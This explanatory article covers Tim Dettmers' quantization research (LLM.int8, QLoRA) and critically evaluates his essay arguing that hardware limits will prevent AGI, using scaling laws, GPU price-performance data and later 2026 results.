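# Tim Dettmers on hardware limits and why AGI will not arrive as predicted

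## Dettmers and his research on running models in fewer bits

Tim Dettmers is a German computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He became known for developing methods to shrink large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can run on hardware that a student or a small company can afford. Many people now know him for "Why AGI Will Not Happen", a December 2025 essay in which he argues that computer chips have almost stopped improving and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do everything humans can, will not arrive as predicted. His doubts about hardware came from his work on shrinking models, which he gave up when he thought there was little left to gain.

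In his blog post *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes his main research goal as making the best AI available and accessible to anyone. In a 2023 conversation with the physicist Steve Hsu, he traced that goal to his own education. Dettmers is dyslexic, and he left school without a diploma after teachers took him for slow. He then did an apprenticeship in mathematical software development and, because he could not enrol at a German university, took a degree in applied mathematics by distance learning. He later moved to Lugano, then to the University of Washington for a doctorate. He also taught himself machine learning on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. He told Hsu that he would not have got there without the internet, and that he wanted people with few resources to have a similar opportunity with language models.

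### What quantization does

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a computer multiplies with the input to produce each word. Each weight usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre chip can hold. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs 35 GB and fits on one chip.

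Using fewer bits can also make the model faster. To produce each word, a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI runs, has to move the weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. When the GPU serves only a few users at a time, this transfer limits its speed, and storing the weights in a quarter of the bits leaves roughly a quarter as much data to move.

The simplest method scales a block of numbers so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, the top of the 8-bit integer range. It then rounds each number to the nearest integer and stores the integers with the block's single scaling factor. Dividing the integers by that factor approximately recovers the original numbers. The table shows this for three numbers, first alone and then in a block that also contains 24, which is twenty times the largest of the three.

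| Original | Stored, block maximum 1.2 | Recovered | Stored, block maximum 24 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −127 | −1.2 | −6 | −1.13 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 0.501 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors of the first kind do little harm. In his talk with Hsu, Dettmers contrasted neural networks with physical simulations, where an early rounding error throws off the whole trajectory. The errors on the right of the table are more harmful, because one large value has used up nearly the whole range and wiped out a small one.

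### Outliers and the 8-bit method

Large models do contain such values. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) located them in the hidden states, the intermediate results that pass from one layer of a model to the next. A hidden state is a grid with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one column for each feature. In smaller models, a few columns sometimes contain values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with such columns jumps from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions they affect jumps from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produces about 150,000 outliers for a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six columns.

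When the team set these columns to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random columns raised it by about 0.1%. The outliers therefore have to be kept at high precision. The better 8-bit methods already gave every row its own scaling factor, but this does not help much when almost every row contains outliers.

LLM.int8() splits the multiplication by column. It multiplies outlier columns, those with any value of magnitude 6 or more, in 16 bits. It multiplies the remaining columns, which hold more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits, then adds the two results. Models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven outlier columns, so the extra memory is about 0.1%.

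A 13-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision and 19.08 with plain 8-bit rounding, which is worse than a model half the size with the same rounding. The LLM.int8() method brings it back to 12.45. The method kept its accuracy up to 175 billion parameters, and it lets a model of that size fit on eight 24 GB consumer cards, where the limit with 16-bit weights was 66 billion. It slows down models below 6.7 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues tested it mainly for inference (running a finished model) and did only preliminary tests on training.

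The sudden jump in outliers that the paper reports near 6.7 billion parameters becomes a smooth curve when one plots outliers against perplexity instead of model size. The number of outlier features rises steadily as prediction improves, which made better models harder to round.

### Why four bits

Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer then asked how many bits per weight let a model answer questions best within a fixed amount of memory. In work from December 2022, they ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, with inputs at 16 bits and weights at 3 to 8 bits. They compared the models by total size in bits. For example, a budget of 35 GB holds 17.5 billion weights at 16 bits, 35 billion at 8, 70 billion at 4 and about 93 billion at 3.

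For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate in almost every case. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the number of weights that fit, and the larger model improves accuracy more than the coarser rounding reduces it. At 3 bits, the rounding errors outweigh the benefit of the extra weights. Only two of the refinements they tried improved the trade-off: dividing the weights into small blocks with separate scaling factors, and choosing better values for the 4-bit codes to represent.

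Dettmers has since written that all these findings ended up in the hardware of Blackwell, the generation of GPUs that NVIDIA announced in 2024. Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, does use small blocks of sixteen numbers each, but it is harder to establish how much of that goes back to him. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents the format as an extension of "microscaling", a separate line of work on block formats, and cites Dettmers for the problem of outliers.

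### Fine-tuning on one card

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, takes far more memory than running it, because the computer has to hold a gradient and the optimizer's running statistics for each weight as well as the weight itself. For a model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuning takes more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per weight. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced this to under 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional graphics card.

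QLoRA stores the original weights in 4 bits, keeps them frozen, and trains only low-rank adapters, small extra matrices whose output is added to that of each frozen layer. It converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication, and later sends the error signal through the frozen weights to the adapters. Because QLoRA uses 4 bits only for storage and 16 bits for arithmetic, it saves memory but doesn't change the number of calculations.

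Part of the accuracy comes from a new number type, 4-bit NormalFloat. A 4-bit code can represent only sixteen values, and trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero. NormalFloat places its values close together near zero and farther apart at the edges, so that each covers an equal share of the curve, and it reserves one code for zero. Across a range of models up to 13 billion parameters, mean perplexity was 34.34 with 4-bit integers, 31.07 with a standard 4-bit floating-point type and 27.41 with NormalFloat.

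The scaling factors also take up memory. A 32-bit factor for each block of 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization rounds the factors to 8 bits, in groups of 256, and cuts this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB on the 65-billion model. Paged optimizers move the optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory when a long input would otherwise overflow the card's memory. Dettmers and colleagues offered no hard measurements of the paging, since such inputs are rare, but saw no slowdown at a batch size of 16.

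QLoRA seems to lose little accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1% with QLoRA and 53.0% with 16-bit adapters.

The team drew attention with Guanaco, a chatbot it made from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 24 hours on one GPU. Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark, but the benchmark has only 80 prompts, GPT-4 did the grading, and the confidence interval is 4.4 points either way. GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first, so Guanaco's score was 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. ChatGPT did slightly better on a larger set of 953 prompts. The team warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. The memory saving is a more solid result because it does not depend on chatbot scores. Dettmers built his methods into bitsandbytes, a free software library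 that later reached millions of downloads a month.

### The case that precision is running out

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error, or loss, from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training text. The standard form is L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E, where everything except N and D is a fitted constant. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits P. After training 465 models at 3 to 16 bits, they found that taking away bits acts much like taking away weights. A model trained throughout at P bits behaves as though it had only

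N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

weights, where γ is another fitted constant. The cube is there because the weights, the activations (the values computed from the input) and the stored attention data each lose precision separately. At 16 bits the bracket is so close to 1 that the last few bits buy almost nothing. At low P it shrinks quickly.

Training in fewer bits also takes less compute. Kumar and colleagues assumed that compute is proportional to N × D × P (parameters × training tokens × bits) and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They found that 7 to 8 bits was best, whatever the compute budget. By this estimate, 16-bit training wastes compute, while training below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger to compensate.

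Their other main result is that rounding a model after training, which is how most people use quantization, does more damage as the ratio of training tokens to weights grows. A plausible reason is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Past a certain point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. Developers had meanwhile been training on more tokens per weight. The usual rule for making the best use of training compute is about 20 tokens per weight, but Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on roughly 2,000, because small, heavily trained models are cheap to run. The earlier finding that 4 bits is almost always best came from comparing models by total bits, without accounting for the amount of training text.

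Dettmers had commented on a draft of the study. In *Scaling laws for precision*, The Decoder's news report on it, he called the study "the most important paper in a long time". He said efficiency researchers had suspected that their data pointed this way and now had evidence. Together with the physical limits of chips, he saw a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. The few remaining ways to gain efficiency were larger data centres, specialized models, and distillation, which trains small models on the output of large ones.

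Dettmers says he switched from quantization to coding agents in August 2024, before the paper came out, and gives diminishing returns in efficiency research as one of his two reasons. Late that year, in Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*, he said he expected Blackwell to make 8-bit training easy, thought 6 bits was borderline and called 4-bit training "quite questionable". He said researchers had "maxed out" this factor.

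He also predicted in that interview that training would need more bits as models used more computation. The formula supports this only if model size stays fixed while the training text grows. When developers can increase both, the best precision does not change with the amount of computation. The study was also small. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 220 million weights, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They called their trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive" and noted that changes to a model's architecture can close much of the gap between low-precision and full-precision models.

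### Training in four bits since 2025

Less than a year later, NVIDIA researchers tested the pessimism about 4-bit training by training a 12-billion-parameter model with most of the multiplication in 4-bit arithmetic. They used 10 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as much text as in Kumar's longest runs. The model's loss stayed within 1% of a matching 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, at 56.67% against 59.52%, though the researchers suspected noise in the tests.

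The recipe needs several safeguards, some of which deal with the outliers that Dettmers described in 2022. It multiplies certain inputs by a random matrix that spreads large values over their neighbours. It rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities based on their distance from each neighbouring value, so that the errors average out. It also keeps some linear layers at higher precision (16% of them in the 12-billion-parameter model), because training breaks down when all of them run at 4 bits.

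That last restriction has been hard to remove. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Their losses were less than 1.2% and 0.81% higher than with 16-bit training. But with all layers at 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes were often ahead at first. This is a reason to be cautious about conclusions on 4-bit training from short runs, and Kumar's runs used far fewer than 150 billion tokens.

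Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, which covers models of up to 124 billion parameters, reports that the fitted gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training narrows as computation grows but does not close. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* warns that switching from 8 bits to 4 can increase the number of tokens a model needs or destabilize its training. A 1% gap in loss can still be worth accepting, since Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit. A full training run may not keep all of that speedup, however, and NVIDIA's study concentrated on accuracy.

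Dettmers was too pessimistic about 4-bit training, which works with precautions. His broader point, that there is little room left to lower precision, has held up better. Chips and software have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now mostly 4. Only two halvings remain before a weight is a single bit, and Kumar's formula predicts steep losses at such low precision.

### From precision to chips

Dettmers advises people on which GPUs to buy on his blog, whose motto is "Making deep learning accessible". He told Interconnects that, when asked for such advice, he had come to think the next generation of GPUs would be more or less the last, though he did not consider this view fully validated. He meant mainly that computation per watt and chip density would not improve much further. He said lower precision had been the main source of efficiency gains and was nearly used up. The remaining gains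 would come from better networking and better-run data centres, which improve the installation around the chip more than the chip itself.

Dettmers had studied some neuroscience, and he told Hsu that humans are smart because they have so many neurons. Most animals cannot get enough energy to support that many, but humans learned to cook and so got more out of their food. From this he had concluded, around 2013, that neural networks were too small and that better ones were "just a matter of computation". Progress over the next decade went further than he had imagined. By the end of 2024 he still thought in terms of computation and energy, but he no longer expected chips to keep providing more computation for less energy.

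## The argument that physical limits rule out AGI

Dettmers published "Why AGI Will Not Happen" on 10 December 2025. He had earlier suggested in a Twitter thread that Gemini, Google's family of models, might signal a plateau in AI progress, and many people replied that he was too pessimistic and that scaling plainly worked. The essay is partly a response to them. He accepts that scaling laws hold, that larger models will perform better and that Gemini is a good model. But he doubts that anyone can keep paying for scaling, because chips have stopped improving and no longer offset its rising cost.

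A month later he disclosed that more than 95% of the essay's text came from an AI model. He had talked into a microphone while doing other things, used AI to turn the transcript into a post in his own style, edited the result and added a few touches by hand. The ideas are his, but the method may explain why the essay sounds like speech, makes sweeping claims, gives few numbers and names no studies except his own work on quantization.

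### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient, but they have helped less with moving numbers to the arithmetic circuits. The resources needed to move them, he writes, grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. Processors have several levels of cache, all built with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic circuits. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip, according to Dettmers. He argues that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does ten billion billion operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

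NVIDIA's published specifications for the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, show how large the imbalance is. The listed speed is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the chip reaches that only when half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary models the peak is about 989 trillion. The memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

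When a model generates an answer for a single user, the chip performs about one operation per byte of weights it reads, because each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, or 16 GB, reading the weights once takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

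Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, reading the weights still takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it needed for one. The two times become equal at about 300 users. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same threshold for GPUs. In practice the saving is smaller because, as Eric Schreiber of the AI company Aleph Alpha explains, the chip must also read each user's key-value cache, the stored attention data for the earlier tokens in that user's conversation.

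The imbalance has also grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Memory makers used to quadruple the capacity of a chip every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats acceleration as a matter of moving less data.

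Dettmers's point is well supported, but the memory bottleneck affects running a model far more than training one, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, whereas training handles many tokens in parallel. In one example from How To Scale Your Model, each of 128 GPUs processes about 16,000 tokens at once, more than fifty times the number needed for the chip's own memory to keep up with its arithmetic. Transfers between chips can still cause delays. To show that training runs will soon stop getting larger, Dettmers needs further premises about returns and hardware.

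### Why linear progress needs exponential resources

Dettmers argues that linear progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. The physical reason is that resources take up space, so they interfere with each other more as more are gathered in one place. The intellectual reason is that ideas overlap, which limits how much refining an existing idea can add. He cites physics, where individuals once made major discoveries but experiments now cost billions of dollars and mostly rule out theories.

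In AI, the premise can be quantified. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, provided that the developer balances model size and data well. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

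Better chips make computation cheaper. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, the research group Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, if a developer starts with a $100 million training run and wants ten times the computation every 2.5 years, the cost rises about fivefold each time, reaching $500 million after the first 2.5 years.

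| Year | Computation | Error | Cost if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | Cost if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2.5 | 10× | 89% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 5 | 100× | 79% | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 7.5 | 1,000× | 71% | $12.5 billion | $100 billion |
| 10 | 10,000× | 63% | $62.5 billion | $1 trillion |

After ten years, the run costs sixteen times what it would have if chips had kept improving, and a trillion dollars is more than any company could spend on one model. This is Dettmers's central argument. But he exaggerates when he writes that improving GPUs used to cancel the growth in resources, so that roughly linear spending bought linear progress. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a fixed budget takes 8.3 years to buy ten times as much. On the faster schedule in the table, the cost rises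 fivefold at each step even while chips improve. Most of the growth in computation comes from larger budgets, so a standstill in chips would bring forward a limit that budgets were going to reach anyway.

The factor of a million also depends on what one counts as error. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, nearly all of which are close to 0.05 when researchers fit a pure power law. But some error is unavoidable because no model can predict every next word, and the standard formula represents this error with a constant, E. When the fit includes E, the exponent for the remaining error rises from 0.05 to 0.154 for DeepMind's 2022 study of scaling, and from 0.048 to 0.074 for the paper's own training runs. Halving the avoidable error would then take about 90 times the computation in the first case and about 12,000 times in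 the second. These are still steep increases, but they are far below a million. A percentage of error also does not translate directly into usefulness, because a slightly better model may finish a task at which the previous one always failed.

Dettmers also doubts that a better design will get around these limits. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, alternates between feed-forward layers, which process what the model already holds at each token, and attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. Dettmers thinks any useful information processing needs both operations, and that the transformer does each in about the simplest way possible. He concludes that it is "close to physically optimal". He expects little from alternatives to attention because they address the same problem.

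Dettmers does not calculate the optimum or the distance to it, and elsewhere in the essay he seems to expect more from research. He warns the leading laboratories that small companies might "innovate beyond scale" and build the best model with far less hardware. If they can, there must still be substantial improvements to find that do not depend on better chips.

### The claim that GPUs peaked in 2018

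According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he writes, manufacturers have added features that each brought a gain once and then ran out:

- 16-bit arithmetic
- Tensor Cores, circuits that do nothing but multiply matrices
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor
- the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that moves blocks of data so that the arithmetic circuits do not have to
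- 8-bit arithmetic
- 4-bit arithmetic

Dettmers thinks the list is now complete. He argues that his own work already found the best number formats, so any further change would trade memory against speed. The only improvements he still expects for the chip itself are faster HBM and advanced packaging that lowers costs. Engineers can still improve racks of GPUs, chiefly by moving key-value caches between them more efficiently, but he expects those gains to run out too, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". That leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling", so scaling would end by December 2027.

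The dates in this account are imprecise. Ma and Patterson date the first generation of HBM to 2013 and the second to 2016, and NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, already combined HBM with 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores. Half of the listed features therefore came before the supposed 2018 peak and cannot explain how GPUs kept improving after it. That peak is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's more recent estimate that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between early 2023 and late 2025.

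Faster HBM and better packaging are also probably not the only improvements left. Ma and Patterson agree with Dettmers about the problem, and they add that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. But they list four possible ways to address the problem. Manufacturers could stack flash memory the way they stack HBM, which would give each machine about ten times the capacity for weights that rarely change. They could put processors close to the memory, or directly underneath it, to shorten the path that data travels. They could also redesign networks to deliver small messages with less delay. All four have drawbacks. For example, flash wears out when a computer writes to it often, and stacked chips are hard to cool. These are research directions and may disappoint, but they are meant to ease the bottleneck that Dettmers considers nearly immovable.

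Dettmers writes that further scaling will become "physically infeasible", although his reasons are mostly economic. Rising costs do imply that scaling must stop at some point. To show that it will stop within one or two years, he would need figures for how much developers can spend, how much power they can obtain and the least improvement they would accept for the money, and the essay gives none.

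### The comparison with the brain

Dettmers illustrates the limit by comparing computers with animals. He writes that a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Humans got past the usual primate limit by cooking, as he had told Hsu, but he believes we have now reached the maximum. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and if they were any bigger, her gut could not extract enough energy from food to keep both alive. He concludes that human intelligence has hit a physical boundary and that digital computation is close to "the same limits".

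The analogy is weak because digestion limits how much energy the brain can use, whereas a company that wants more power for its computers can build another power plant. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts. A 200-megawatt site uses as much power as ten million brains. Electricity is expensive and slow to arrange, so energy may well restrict AI, but that restriction is unrelated to the one that limited the brain's evolution.

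The brain also shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on 20 watts. Dettmers knows this figure, but in an online comment under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that the brain's computation is many orders of magnitude denser than that of any classical computer we will ever be able to design. He argued that a silicon copy would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture one even with perfect cooling. This is a serious argument and fits his view that chips have little room left to improve, but it describes a limit on one way of building computers, not on intelligence in general. A reader named dirk bruere complained in a December 2025 comment on the essay that Dettmers had left out analog devices such as memristors, which might be far more efficient. Such devices would first have to work at scale, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) does not count brain-inspired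 or light-based chips as ready for the largest models either.

### AGI and physical work

Dettmers's conclusion about AGI depends heavily on how he defines AGI. He says that when he asks people in the Bay Area what it is, they leave out physical tasks and ignore the resources it would need. For him, true AGI can do everything humans can, including economically useful work in the physical world, which he calls the largest sector of the economy.

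He then argues that robots will not reach AGI. Robot learning follows scaling laws much like those of language models, so it needs enormous amounts of data. Language models could use text already on the internet, but someone has to collect robot data in the real world. Collecting it is too expensive, and the real world has too much detail. He also sees little demand for general-purpose robots. Specialized machines already do factory work faster and more precisely than they could, and China has factories that run without people. He considers most of the remaining problems not worth solving. Nobody has taught a robot to stitch sleeves onto a T-shirt, but he sees little money in it, and he would rather spend two minutes unloading his dishwasher than have a robot do it.

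The point about data is the stronger of the two, though he does not discuss simulation or video, which roboticists use as cheaper substitutes. The point about demand conflicts with his own definition. If physical work is the largest part of the economy and people still do most of it, then the tasks that robots cannot yet do must be worth a great deal in total. Sewing, for example, employs tens of millions of people. Machines have not replaced them partly because their wages are low, which matters less when robots become cheaper. Bruere suggested another use, caring for old people and people with dementia, where demand is large and a factory machine is no help.

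Even if Dettmers is right about robots, his conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. An AI system could do all the world's programming, accounting and theoretical science without being AGI in his sense. Many forecasts of AGI are about this kind of work, so they could come true even if the cost of robot data holds back household robots. His definition is defensible, since "everything humans can do" includes plumbing and nursing. But a system's inability to do physical work will not change the minds of people who fear or hope that it will automate research.

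Dettmers has a separate answer about desk work. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. He still expects people to keep their jobs, because computing power is finite. Even an agent that can do everything "cannot do everything at the same time", so someone has to decide which tasks are worth its time, and he thinks people will want to make that decision themselves. This is a reasonable argument that human preferences will continue to matter, but it gives no reason to think that AI will be unable to do the work.

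### Superintelligence without a runaway

Dettmers also concludes that superintelligence is a fantasy. He is referring to the idea that AI will become as capable as its makers and then improve itself repeatedly, faster each time because each improvement makes it better at the task. He objects to treating intelligence as something abstract, since any improvement takes resources. Even a superintelligence that used resources more efficiently than people do would need exponentially more of them for linear gains. It could escape this for a while by moving to a new problem, much as chipmakers moved from one feature to the next, but each problem would run into diminishing returns. He therefore expects such a system to fill gaps in what AI can do without advancing the frontier.

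Dettmers sees little room for runaway AI progress in hardware or software. He argues that GPUs have no important improvements left, and that better high-bandwidth memory depends on development, manufacturing and testing, which greater intelligence would not speed up. He considers the transformer nearly optimal, and describes running models efficiently for many users as a largely solved engineering problem that needs patience more than creativity. He concedes that a superintelligence might help spread AI through the economy, but says the bottleneck there is adoption.

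Diminishing returns count against the idea that self-improvement must accelerate without end, but they do not set a ceiling at or near human ability. Progress could slow at every step and still produce AI far more capable than people, which is what many researchers mean by superintelligence, whether or not it arrives suddenly. To rule that out, Dettmers has to rely on the claim that chips, architectures and software are all already close to their limits. If any of them can still be improved substantially, an AI system that does research could help find the improvements, which would then be used to build the next system.

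## Whether chips, scaling and self-improvement are near their limits

### How much a dollar of hardware buys

Checking the claim that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 requires comparing chips at the same precision, so that gains from using fewer bits do not count as better hardware. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's data sheets. The prices are rough market figures because NVIDIA publishes no list prices for these chips.

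| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200, Blackwell (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 0.9 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Approximate price | $10,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Operations per second per dollar | 12.5 billion | 33 billion | 64 billion |
| Bandwidth per dollar, bytes per second | 90 million | 112 million | 229 million |

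Neither arithmetic per dollar nor bandwidth per dollar peaked in 2018. A dollar buys about five times as much arithmetic on a B200 as on a V100, and two and a half times as much bandwidth. Bandwidth supports Dettmers's case better, because it limits a model that serves few users and rose by only a quarter per dollar between the V100 and the H100. But bandwidth per dollar then doubled with Blackwell, the B200's generation. NVIDIA has announced 22 trillion bytes a second for Rubin, the next generation, and a Rubin chip would offer more bandwidth per dollar than a B200 unless it cost more than about $96,000. Dettmers did expect memory to get faster, so Rubin counts more against his headline claim than against the details of his argument.

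His case looks better given where the gains come from. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print, and each is only 14% faster than an H100 at 16 bits. *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's findings on NVIDIA's claim that Blackwell runs models up to 30 times faster than the previous generation. NVIDIA had compared 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. Without that advantage the gain was about 18-fold, and at equal precision and equal power it was 47%.

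The 30-fold claim was for a rack of 72 linked GPUs, and most customers care about what the whole rack can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Dettmers expects such system-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027, so he will have been wrong if the two growth rates are still this far apart in 2028.

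### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within a week in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at Together AI. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks AI is far from reaching them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that models lag behind hardware, because the models of December 2025 were trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute.

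The inference figure is a weaker objection than it seems, because the memory limit would lead us to expect it. On an H100 serving a single user, memory alone limits utilization to about 0.3%, and with 30 users the limit is still only 10%. Fu and Dettmers are largely describing the same fact.

Software can still use some of the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, which Together AI works on, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If three predictions are right, the chip produces at least three tokens instead of one for a single read of the large model's weights. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

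Memory explains less of the low utilization in training, where the chip handles many tokens at once. But both models Fu names are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. This design needs less arithmetic but more traffic between chips, so part of the missing 80% is a side effect of reducing the total computation. The rest may be waste that better software could recover. Even perfect utilization would give only a one-time fivefold gain, which could postpone the limit Dettmers describes but not remove it. By the 2020 scaling law his argument relies on, five times the computation cuts a model's error by about 8%.

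In pointing out the lag, Fu was in effect predicting that better models would come from chips companies had already bought. He therefore had good reason to expect progress in 2026 whatever happened to the next generation of GPUs.

Dettmers and Fu appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* on 22 January 2026. Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data, and Fu focused on unused capacity. They agreed that AI has its effect by being useful and widely adopted, and that agents had become good enough to change how people work. Fu's example was writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, which the episode's description calls "final boss" work. The discussion ended with designs beyond the classic transformer, such as the state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory instead of keeping attention data for every token. Real systems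 already use state-space models, which is in some tension with Dettmers's view that the transformer is close to optimal.

A fair test of their dispute would measure the speedup from better software while keeping the chip, the model and the number of users fixed.

### Scaling after a year

Dettmers forecasts that scaling will end by December 2027, so progress in 2026 cannot refute that forecast. But his suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau has already proved wrong. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.2 Pro, released the day after his essay, scored 155. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The best score rose 19 points in the eleven months after the essay, compared with about 10 points in the eight months before it.

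The laboratories also released data directly relevant to scaling. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Companies normally keep the loss from this stage secret, but Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, measured on company code held out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

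Most of that improvement was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the 2020 scaling law held for OpenAI's code, reducing loss from 0.904 to 0.761 by increasing computation alone would take about 30 times as much computation.

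Anthropic's figures also show a steeper fall in 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and first author on the 2020 study, released them in response to OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026): 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's, but the two curves have a similar shape.

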